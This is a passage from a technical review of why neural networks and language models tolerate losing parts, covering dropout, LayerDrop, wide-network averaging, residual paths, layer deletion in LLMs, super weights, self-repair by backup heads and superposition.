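| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With only one unit, training settles at half the correct output, and the network stays wrong after dropout is switched off. Adding copies of the unit reduces this error. Segee's networks showed a similar trade-off, since training with failing neurons made them less accurate when intact.

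Srivastava and colleagues called copying a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. Judd and Munro's network used six units to repeat each of two bits three times, but five units are enough to correct any single error if they use the patterns 00000, 01011, 10101 and 11110. Every copy also takes up a unit that could detect something else, so Srivastava and colleagues expected the units in a layer to learn different things.

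The calculation above assumes there are units to spare, so it leaves out this competition. Units with overlapping functions also reduce the variance, even if they aren't exact copies, because the variance on a given input depends only on how much each unit contributes on that input.

### Weight decay and copies

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, has no such preference. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Splitting it into *k* copies and dividing all their incoming and outgoing weights by √*k* changes neither the network's function nor the penalty. Each copy's output is 1/√*k* of the original, and its smaller outgoing weights reduce its contribution to 1/*k*, so the *k* contributions add up to the original. Each copy's squared weights also sum to 1/*k* of the original sum, so the total penalty is the same.

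For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 turns an input of 1 into 4, and its squared weights sum to 8. Replacing it with four units, each with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, keeps the total output and the sum of squared weights the same. But under dropout at *p* = 0.5, the variance of the output falls from 16 to 4.

If one of two copies does a fraction *α* of the work and the other does the rest, with weights scaled by √*α* and √(1 − *α*), the weight-decay penalty is the same for every *α*. One copy can therefore shrink to nothing while the other takes over, without changing the loss. Chance can eliminate one of two equally good genes in the same way. Dropout prevents this drift because the variance it adds is proportional to *α*² + (1 − *α*)², which is smallest when the copies share the work equally.

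### Equal and aligned units

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a general form of this result for linear networks with one hidden layer. Averaged over the random choices, dropout adds to the squared error a penalty of

((1 − *p*)/*p*) Σ ‖**u**ᵢ‖² ‖**v**ᵢ‖²,

where **v**ᵢ and **u**ᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit *i*, and the bars denote a vector's length. At every global minimum, the product ‖**u**ᵢ‖‖**v**ᵢ‖ is the same for all hidden units, so no unit matters much more than the rest. In simulations with 20 and 80 hidden units, the differences between units disappeared during training, and they disappeared faster at higher dropout rates.

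Units with equal influence are not necessarily redundant, since twenty equally important units could each compute something different. But Mianjy and colleagues also proved that dropout weakens everything the network computes and can remove the weakest parts entirely. This can leave fewer independent computations than units, in which case the units must overlap in what they compute. In a linear network with a single output, the best solution under dropout makes every hidden unit a copy of the others, apart from differences in scale or sign that cancel out.

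Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with dropout in the last hidden layer. The penalty in these networks is proportional to the sum of the neurons' squared contributions over all the training examples. Suppose two neurons must together produce the outputs (2, 4) on two examples. If they contribute (2, 0) and (0, 4), the squares sum to 4 + 16 = 20. If each contributes (1, 2), the sum is only 10. The penalty therefore pushes both neurons toward the same pattern.

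To test this, Zhang and Xu trained a network of 1,000 hidden neurons to fit a curve, starting from parameters at which neurons normally keep their random orientations. The neurons' incoming weights gathered into a few directions with dropout but hardly moved without it. Training on minibatches of two examples without dropout also produced no significant alignment. This may not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding of clusters of identical neurons, which they attributed to minibatch noise, because the attraction they describe is generally stronger at higher learning rates and Zhang and Xu used a low rate of 0.001 in that test.

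Dropout might align neurons because it changes the average loss or because it makes the updates noisy. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated these effects in controlled experiments and found that both influence training. The distinction matters for the origin of robustness because the change in the average loss directly penalises dependence on parts that may be missing, whereas noisy updates can create copies of neurons for reasons unrelated to the protection they give.

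The evidence suggests that neurons align because of the average loss. Zhang and Xu first trained a network without dropout until its loss was small, then continued either with dropout or with the average penalty alone, which removes no neurons and adds no randomness. The neurons became aligned in both cases. Networks trained on 1,000 digit images with either dropout or the penalty had similar accuracy on new images, above 88%, compared with 79% for a network trained with neither.

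Zhang and Xu interpret alignment as simplification, because a network of aligned neurons is equivalent to a narrower one. The wide network's redundant neurons would also protect it against deletions. But their experiments measured alignment, accuracy and sensitivity to small changes in the weights, which don't establish how well a network survives losing neurons.

### Tolerance beyond the dropout rate

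If dropout produces only enough redundancy to survive dropout, the protection should fail soon after the losses exceed those in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, made this argument for a network that memorises its training data. At a dropout rate of 0.1, two copies of a neuron are both missing 1% of the time. If a researcher ablates 60% of the neurons, the chance of losing both is 36%. More copies would help, but training at a rate of 0.1 does little to favour them.

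Researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either the correct labels or random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. They then set more and more neurons to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

All the networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing neurons reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels soon began to fail, and those trained at higher dropout rates tolerated losing more neurons. If the protection has an adaptive origin, it should match the damage in training in this way.

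The networks with correct labels remained accurate well beyond their dropout rates, and the three rates produced similar tolerance, so most of this tolerance probably did not come from dropout. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network that finds the real pattern in the data needs less of its capacity than one that memorises, so a random deletion is less likely to hit something important. The tolerance would then be intrinsic in origin. A network trained for equally long without dropout would be a better control, but the dropout networks trained for 5,000 passes through the data and the others for only 640.

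Other results from the same study show tolerance without dropout. Among 200 image classifiers with the same architecture and training data, the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity using its average and spread in the current minibatch, were consistently more robust than networks trained without it. Batch normalization never removes a neuron, so a network can tolerate ablation well without having trained with missing parts.

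### Training without whole layers

Researchers can also drop larger components. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (Fan, Grave and Joulin, 2019) introduced LayerDrop, which randomly skips entire transformer layers during training so that researchers can later cut one deep model down to any smaller size without retraining it.

A 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop at a drop rate of 0.2 was missing about three layers at a time during training. Removing every other layer after training left an eight-layer model with a perplexity of 20.78 on held-out text, which further training lowered only to 20.56. Models trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when they lost layers in the same way, and even eight-layer models trained from scratch did worse than the shortened one.

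This is strong evidence that training a network with a particular kind of part missing can make it tolerate losing that kind of part. Higher drop rates in training also gave better results when the researchers removed many layers. But the network tolerated more damage than was usual in training, since a 16-layer model with a drop rate of 0.2 still worked with half its layers gone, although it loses eight or more layers in only about 0.7% of training passes.

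It did not tolerate every combination of losses. Removing the first or last half of the layers was especially harmful, because the remaining layers could not process the input or prepare the output. The first and last layers were also the most important individually.

LayerDrop improved the intact 16-layer model's perplexity from 18.7 to 18.3 on a fairly small dataset, where overfitting is a problem. Training with missing parts can therefore produce robustness without reducing intact performance, and an improvement in intact performance does not show that the robustness was a by-product.

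### Can dropout train a later unit to compensate?

Copies in the same layer cannot respond when one of them disappears, but a later unit can. Suppose an earlier unit contributes *r*, which dropout makes 2 or 0 with equal probability, and a later unit reads *r* and adds *c*(1 − *r*). The total is

*r* + *c*(1 − *r*),

with an average of 1 and a variance of (1 − *c*)². Training lowers the variance to zero by raising *c* to 1. In the intact network, *r* is 1 and the later unit adds nothing. If a researcher ablates the earlier unit, *r* is 0 and the later unit adds 1, replacing the whole contribution.

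So dropout can, in principle, produce a dormant backup. If dropout also drops the later unit half the time, the best value of *c* is 0.5, which still halves the variance and restores half the contribution after an ablation. The response is gradual, with a slope of −*c*, like that of the counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produced GPT-2's backup heads, and this is one possible mechanism, though McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout.

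With LayerDrop, later layers could learn to compensate for the loss of a whole earlier layer, because they train on residual streams with and without that layer's output. Fan and colleagues measured only the model's overall performance, so their results do not show whether later layers compensated.

### What GPT-2's dropout removes

Most language models that used dropout did not lose whole heads or layers in training. The documentation for Hugging Face's widely used version of GPT-2 lists default dropout rates of 0.1 for the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), the attention probabilities and the layer outputs, but no setting that drops a whole head or layer.

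In GPT-2 small, a layer adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position. Dropout sets about 77 of them to zero and enlarges the rest by 11%. All the heads in an attention layer contribute to the same vector, so this weakens each head a little without removing any. The chance of losing all 768 numbers at once is 0.1⁷⁶⁸, which is effectively zero. If this kind of dropout makes the model tolerate the complete loss of a head, that tolerance would be congruent, because the model was trained under a different perturbation.

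Dropout on the attention probabilities can come much closer to removing a head. It sets to zero some of the probabilities that determine how much the head draws on each earlier token. A head that spreads its attention over fifty tokens loses only a few of its sources, but one that draws almost entirely on one token loses nearly its whole output the 10% of the time that dropout removes that token's probability. Name movers draw mainly on one name, so training may often have come close to ablating them one at a time. Dropout would remove the same connection from all three name movers at once in about one case in a thousand.

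The mismatch in scale therefore weakens the case that dropout causes self-repair, but less for sharply focused heads than for whole layers. Training models that differ only in their attention dropout would test this. If attention dropout is responsible, compensation should increase most for heads that concentrate on a single token.

### Matched models with and without dropout

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models that differed only in dropout. They used BERT, which fills in hidden words, and the 160-million-parameter and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token. The dropout rates ranged from 0 to 0.3, and some models had dropout only during the first 35% of training.

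The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Even dropout limited to the early part of training made the models worse. Developers usually train large language models on each piece of text only once, so there is little overfitting for dropout to reduce. They have largely stopped using dropout for this kind of training, so it cannot be a general explanation for robustness in current models.

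Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. They shuffled the answers to factual statements so that subjects were paired with wrong objects, trained the model to give the new answers, and tested it on other wordings of the same statements. MEND, an editing method that uses gradients to calculate changes to the weights, worked slightly but significantly better in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which changes the model's internal vectors instead, worked equally well in models trained with or without dropout.

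Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit may change one copy and leave the others. This would fit the calculation in which dropout favours copies, but the evidence is indirect because nobody located or ablated the copies. The models without dropout were also better in general, which could have made them easier to edit. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference with ReFT to the way it edits, but the results from only one of the two methods support their hypothesis.

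No published study appears to have measured self-repair in a matched pair of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on self-repair in October 2026, mention none. Liu and colleagues released their models, so researchers could ablate the same kinds of heads in the Pythia versions and apply Rushing and Nanda's formula. They would need to compare models at equal loss, because dropout also changed how well the models predicted text. If self-repair increased with the dropout rate, dropout would be one of its causes. Any self-repair that remained at a dropout rate of zero would need another explanation.

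## Excess parameters and residual connections

Networks trained without dropout can also tolerate losing parts, so dropout can't be the only cause. Two other candidates are excess parameters and residual connections, which most modern networks use to carry signals past each layer. Neither exposes the network to missing parts during training, so any tolerance they produce is intrinsic.

### Wide networks as averages

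In a wide layer, each neuron may supply such a small share of the output that losing it hardly matters. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a strong version of this for a network with one hidden layer of *N* neurons:

output = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ᵢ σ(**x**, **w**ᵢ),

where σ(**x**, **w**ᵢ) is the response of neuron *i* to the input **x**, **w**ᵢ holds its incoming weights and *a*ᵢ is its outgoing weight. After training, they delete all but *M* neurons and rescale the rest by dividing by *M* instead of *N*. If the learning rate is small enough, the loss changes by at most a constant times

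√(log *M* / *M*).

A network with a small change is called "dropout stable", although its training involves no dropout. The bound depends on the number of neurons left, not on the original number. It falls from 0.21 times the constant with 100 neurons left to 0.03 times the constant with 10,000 left.

The proof relies on the fact that, during training, the neurons of a very wide network behave almost like independent draws from the same distribution. The output is then the average of a large sample, so a smaller sample gives nearly the same output. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. If the neurons' contributions have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 of them is typically off by 0.2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02.

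The theorem assumes squared error, independent starting weights and training that uses each example only once. For deeper networks, the first and last layers must also keep their random starting weights, and the bound rises to about √((*d* + log *M*)/*M*), where *d* is the input dimension. The bound's constant grows exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weak for long training. The neurons to delete must also be chosen independently of the trained weights, because deleting every neuron that raises the output, for example, could ruin a network of any width.

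Their experiments dropped several of these assumptions and trained every layer. In networks with 3,200 neurons per layer, deleting half the neurons in each layer raised the error from under 2% to about 3% on handwritten digits, and from under 14% to under 16% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 12,800 neurons per layer, the increase was 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on digits, but 3.6 points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. The change in loss shrank with width in much the same way before, midway through and at the end of training, so training seems to have preserved this stability rather than created it.

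In these networks, the researchers, not the surviving neurons, compensate for the deleted neurons by rescaling the output. Without rescaling, deleting half the neurons would roughly halve the output of a two-layer network, and deleting one of 3,200 would change it by about 0.03%.

### What the spare neurons do

A layer can have spare neurons because it contains several versions of the same information. For *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues trained wide image classifiers without dropout, then kept only a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer. When that layer had 512 neurons, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough.

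Doimo and colleagues could reconstruct the activity of a whole layer almost perfectly from a sufficiently large group of its neurons, using a linear formula. The small errors were nearly uncorrelated. Each such group, which they call a clone, therefore carried the same information as the full layer, plus independent noise. A wider layer contains more clones, and averaging over them reduces the noise. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly halves the gap between the network's error and that of a large ensemble of networks.

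Wide networks did not form clones without weight decay, and the clones became complete only after the network classified every training image correctly. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, had 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer but still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and it had no clones. Language models never predict their training text perfectly, so if the same condition applies to them, they should not have clones of this kind. The role of weight decay is unexplained. Splitting a neuron into copies leaves the weight-decay penalty unchanged, so the penalty must help clones form indirectly.

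A network with several copies of a unit may still fail if it loses one. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunable units, whose removal hardly changes the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of that of other units in the same layer. Suppose two identical units each have an activity of 1, and the correct output is 1. If their outgoing weights are 1 and 0, the second unit is both redundant and prunable. If the weights are instead large, opposite in sign and nearly cancel, as in Segee's fragile networks, both units are still redundant, but deleting either one ruins the output. A unit can also be prunable without being redundant, if it detects something no other unit detects but has an outgoing weight of zero. Researchers therefore need to ablate neurons, rather than count similar ones, to find out which ones a network can lose.

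To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues ablated random units until 20% of the network's answers changed. When they doubled a network's width, the number of prunable units, redundant units or both usually more than doubled. The number of units that were not spare also grew, so the wider networks did not simply add spares to a fixed core. A fixed core would also have made the number of prunable units more than double. If 100 units were enough for a task, a layer of 200 could spare 100 and a layer of 400 could spare 300.

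The starting weights affected which kind of spare unit developed. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in width and in the variance of their starting weights. With one common choice of variance, wide networks tolerated far more random ablations than narrow ones. With another, tolerance increased much less with width, but the units became much more correlated with one another. Dropout and weight decay had only modest effects on these trends. An arbitrary choice of variance can influence how well a network tolerates losing units, even if wider versions remain just as accurate when intact.

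### Residual networks as sums of paths

Width can explain why a network tolerates losing neurons, but not why it tolerates losing a whole layer. In a plain network, every signal has to pass through every layer. A residual connection adds each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. With two layers, an input *y*₀ becomes

*y*₂ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)).

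Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described a residual network as a collection of paths. A signal can go through each layer or around it, so *n* layers give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a layer leaves half of these paths intact.

In tests on image classifiers, deleting any layer of VGG, a 15-layer network without residual connections, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks of layers, deleting one block made almost no difference unless it was one of the few that shrink the image. Deleting ten blocks raised the error from 6% to about 20%. With twenty missing, performance fell severely.

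The residual network was trained with all its blocks in place. Veit and colleagues trained another with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training as LayerDrop skips transformer layers, and it was only slightly more tolerant of single deletions. Most of the tolerance therefore arose without training on missing blocks. The comparison with VGG overstates the effect of the residual connections, though, because one block of 54 probably does a smaller share of the network's computation than one layer of 15.

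The tolerance depends on how much each path contributes as well as on how many paths stay open. Suppose *f*₁ and *f*₂ each multiply their input by 0.1. An input of 1 then gives 1 along the path that skips both layers, 0.1 along each path through one layer and 0.01 along the path through both, for a total of 1.21. Deleting the first layer closes two of the four paths but removes only 0.11, or 9% of the output. If both functions multiplied their input by 1 instead, every path would contribute 1, and the same deletion would remove half the output. A residual network therefore tolerates losing a layer most easily when that layer changes the stream only slightly.

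### Deleting layers from language models

Language models show much the same tolerance. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer of a transformer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training, and models with more layers were more tolerant. The first layer was again an exception, and deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that the deleted layers were useful, because deleting a layer that did nothing would do no more harm than moving it.

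GPT-2 tolerated the deletion of a layer better than Pythia did. Lad and colleagues suspect this is partly because GPT-2 was trained with dropout. But GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less of the model, and comparing the two models can't separate this effect from that of dropout.

Researchers can delete many layers at once if they choose them well. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers that hardly change the direction of the residual stream. They measured the change from the stream **x** before a block to the stream **y** after it by

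*d* = (1/π) arccos(**x** · **y** / ‖**x**‖‖**y**‖),

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. They removed the block with the smallest *d*, then briefly trained the shortened model to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to chance. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. The repair training delayed the drop only slightly, so most of this tolerance was already present in the original model.

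These models could do without many layers when tested on MMLU, much as yeast cells can do without some genes in a rich medium. But their loss on ordinary text rose steadily as layers were removed, and Llama-2 70B became worse at school mathematics and common-sense questions with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

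### How normalization makes deep layers nearly inert

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute much of this tolerance to a particular design choice. Transformers use layer normalization (LN), which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models normalize each layer's input, a design known as Pre-LN, while the original transformer normalized the sum after each layer, which is Post-LN:

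Pre-LN: *x* + *f*(LN(*x*))

Post-LN: LN(*x* + *f*(*x*)).

With Pre-LN, the stream grows as each layer adds to it, but every layer's input is normalized to the same size. If the layers' outputs also stay about the same size, later layers change the stream proportionally less. Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The first layer turns the stream by 45 degrees. By the hundredth layer, the stream is 10 units long, and the same addition turns it by less than 6 degrees. Under simplifying assumptions, Sun and colleagues proved that the stream's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Near the exponential limit, deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

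To test the explanation, they trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalization, a comparison taken from *Mix-LN* (2024). In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first made almost no difference. In the Post-LN model, removing early layers had little effect, but the deep ones were important. At this size the two models predicted text about equally well, with perplexities of 26.7 and 27.0. The choice of normalization therefore determined which layers a model could lose, even though neither model had lost any in training.

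Sun and colleagues then modified Pre-LN by dividing the normalized input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, which they call LayerNorm Scaling. This slowed the stream's growth, reducing its variance in the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. Removing deep layers now did more harm, but the intact model improved, with perplexity falling from 26.7 to 25.8, and from 17.0 to 15.7 in a model with a billion parameters. This implies that removing deep layers from the ordinary Pre-LN model was harmless largely because they did little. If they had been valuable spares, making them harder to lose should not have come with better predictions.

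Later work supports the link between normalization and depth better than it supports LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on far more text than Sun and colleagues had used for their small models. LayerNorm Scaling did not make the later layers more useful, and by some measures models with it came close to their final predictions at even earlier layers than ordinary models did. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling performed worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256.

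Kapl and colleagues had more success by changing the training procedure. They began with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers, which then diverged as training continued. The finished models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones of the same size and did better on mathematical word problems. Skipping their late layers did more damage than it did in ordinary models, but swapping whole blocks of middle layers did less, so neither test alone measures a model's general robustness.

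Depth can also remain useful in much deeper models. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained Post-LN models with modified residual connections at depths of more than 1,000 layers, and these outperformed Pre-LN models at every depth from 64 to 1,024. They compared how well the models predicted text, which does not show how well the models would tolerate losing a layer. But the result suggests that the weak contribution of deep layers comes from certain designs and is not inevitable in deep models.

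### Single weights that ruin a model

Excess parameters do not protect a network against every loss. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting one parameter to zero can raise a language model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. In an example from Apple's *The "Super Weight"*, Llama-7B completed a sentence sensibly but produced gibberish after the researchers removed one such weight.

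These "super weights" produce rare, extremely large activations, which Yu and colleagues use to locate them in a single run of the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed their importance in two OLMo models and some others, but found that searching for unusually large weights does not reveal the critical ones in every modern model. Importance is also concentrated in some larger components. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of them are pivotal.

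Super weights are consistent with Shevchenko and Mondelli's theorem, because its assumptions exclude them. Under those assumptions, each neuron's share of the output is at most a constant divided by the layer's width, *N*, so no neuron can dominate a wide layer. Ordinary transformers do not enforce such a limit. Zeroing one of seven billion parameters at random will also almost certainly miss the critical one.

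### Passive tolerance and active compensation

A network's size and architecture can make an ablation harmless without any other part responding to it. The removed part may have contributed almost nothing, like many deep layers in Pre-LN models, or it may have been one of many small contributors, like a neuron in a wide layer. In both cases, its direct effect on the output was already small. By contrast, the name movers in GPT-2 small had a large direct effect, but removing them did little harm, so the rest of the model must have responded.

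Joint ablations are less conclusive, because passive averaging can look like compensation. Suppose 100 neurons each supply a hundredth of a correct output of 1. Deleting one raises the squared error by 0.0001, and deleting ten raises it by 0.01, which is ten times the sum of the ten separate increases, even though no remaining neuron has changed its output. Passive averaging cannot explain why ablating the name movers and their backups together reduced the margin by more than the sum of the separate reductions, because contributions to the margin add up if no component responds to the ablation.

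Some of the response to losing a head still comes from the architecture. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalization then scales up what remains. If the correct token's logit is 15, a 2% increase adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. A transformer thus does automatically part of the rescaling that Shevchenko and Mondelli applied by hand to the surviving neurons.

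The rest of self-repair depends on later heads and neurons changing what they add. Extra layers provide more places where this can happen, and residual connections let later layers receive a usable signal after an earlier layer is removed. But spare capacity does not explain why training would make a later layer contribute more to the right answer when an earlier one fails. Training could just as well leave the later layer idle, or have it do the same thing regardless of what earlier layers do.

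Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes, but larger models also predict text better, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. A better experiment would train transformers of different widths and depths without dropout, stop each at the same loss, and measure self-repair with the final rescaling held fixed. If excess parameters cause active compensation, the share of a head's direct effect that later components restore should increase with size. If they provide only passive tolerance, that share should stay the same, and larger models should lose less from each ablation because each head contributes less.

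## Superposition as a possible source of redundancy

Superposition is another proposed cause of self-repair. It starts from a shortage of capacity, whereas excess parameters would make a network robust by giving it more capacity than it needs. McGrath and colleagues note in their open questions that others have suggested superposition as an alternative to natural dropout, but they did not test it.

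### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and a layer of *m* neurons has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a small network can represent more than *m* features by letting their directions overlap, which they call superposition. Their networks compress a list of feature values **x** into a smaller hidden layer **h** and then reconstruct it:

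**h** = *W***x**, **x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**),

where each column of *W* is the direction of one feature and **b** is a list of constants.

In an example with three features, two neurons and **b** = 0, the feature directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so the overlap (the dot product) between any two is −½. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the reconstruction before the ReLU is (1, −½, −½). The ReLU removes the two −½ terms, which are interference, so the result is exact. If the first two features are on, each with a value of 1, the reconstruction before the ReLU is (½, ½, −1), and both come out at half their true value. If all three are on at 1, the directions cancel and both neurons are at 0, just as they are when no feature is on, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

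Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each one is rarely on. If each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the average squared error is

1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³.

If two features get a neuron each and the output for the third is always zero, the average error is *p*, the fraction of the time each feature is on. When features are on 5% of the time, superposition has a much lower error, 0.004 against 0.05. When they are on half the time, its error is slightly higher, 0.56 against 0.50.

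Trained networks also store more features when each feature is on less often. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two neurons to represent five features of different importance. When all five were usually on, the network stored only the two most important. When each was off 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

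### Spreading a feature over many neurons

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and represents each feature as a direction with one entry per neuron, randomly set to 0.1 or −0.1. Deleting one neuron removes 1% of each feature's signal. If every feature had its own neuron, the same deletion would erase one feature.

The deletion hardly changes the interference either. If *k* other features are on and *q* of the *m* neurons are missing, the typical interference, as a share of the remaining signal, is

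√(*k* / (*m* − *q*)).

With four other features on, this share is 0.200 in the intact layer, 0.201 with one neuron missing and 0.283 with fifty missing. A network that can filter out the interference in the intact layer will probably still work after losing one neuron.

But the protection comes from spreading features across neurons, which a network can do without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features with a neuron each. Rotating their directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions stay at right angles. In the layer of 100 neurons, up to 100 features could have directions at right angles with the same entries of 0.1 and −0.1. Interference would then be zero in the intact layer and about 0.02 after one deletion, a tenth of the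 interference in the superposed layer before any deletion. Superposition therefore only reduces the margin for error.

### The room that redundancy needs

Spreading also protects less as the layer fills up. Consider a layer of two neurons that loses one of them at random while one feature is on:

| Features stored | Average squared error if each uses one neuron | Average squared error if each uses both neurons equally |
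|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Four, in opposite pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When one of the two neurons is deleted, a single feature spread over both always keeps half its signal. With four features, the active one keeps half, but the deletion also makes another feature appear half on. This false signal cancels the benefit of spreading.

In the three-feature example, suppose the first feature points along the first neuron. Deleting that neuron erases the first feature and leaves the other two at 75%. Deleting the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two produce identical activations, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

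*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this competition in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives. These fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the three-feature example, each feature has a capacity of 2/3, so the three together use up both dimensions. A network that kept an independent copy of one feature would have less capacity for the others.

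### Components that remove interference

Spreading alone cannot explain self-repair, which requires later components to respond when an earlier one is lost. Components that remove interference could respond in this way. Elhage and colleagues found a simple case of interference removal in a network trained to compute absolute values. One neuron wrongly excited the output for an unrelated feature, and another neuron inhibited that output to compensate.

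Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later component subtracts 0.3 of this as interference. Ablating the head leaves the later component nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 0.7 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda's formula counts the 0.3 difference as self-repair, although no backup has taken over. Such robustness would have a congruent origin, since training favoured the later component for reducing interference rather than for coping with a missing head.

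Language models contain components that behave like this. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that lower the logit of the most likely token, and lower it less when an attention layer that had raised it is ablated. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes this weakening of suppression from the response of backup heads. In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed, one by one, ten retrieval heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text. The backup heads contributed more as more heads were removed, while the heads that suppress copied tokens had almost stopped suppressing them by the tenth removal.

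The two responses seem to have different triggers. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, the suppressing heads' contribution to the correct answer still rose, but the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. Reduced suppression can therefore explain only part of the repair. It is also unclear whether suppression is related to superposition. A component that lowers the most likely token's logit may be correcting overconfident predictions, which could be necessary even in a network with no overlapping features.

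### Dropout in small autoencoders

If superposition protected networks against missing neurons, training with dropout should encourage it. The LessWrong forum post *superposition and dropout* tested this by adding dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' networks. With five features and two neurons, networks without dropout again arranged the features in a pentagon when features were sparsest. Networks with dropout stored at most four features, in opposite pairs, with each pair lying along a single neuron. Networks with 20 features and five neurons also showed less superposition under dropout when features were sparse.

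Dropout at a rate of 0.4 made reconstruction worse, so the networks might have had less superposition because they had learned less. But a network trained without dropout still had much more superposition when its training was stopped early, at the same level of performance as the one with dropout. A dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both superposition and performance.

In one case, however, dropout slightly increased superposition. When features were rarely off and differed in importance, it led the network to store the less important ones weakly. A second post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, used equally important features and also found that dropout generally reduced superposition, but low dropout rates increased it at some levels of sparsity. Features lined up with single neurons only at dropout rates above about 50%, and at low rates they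 tended to lie away from single-neuron directions.

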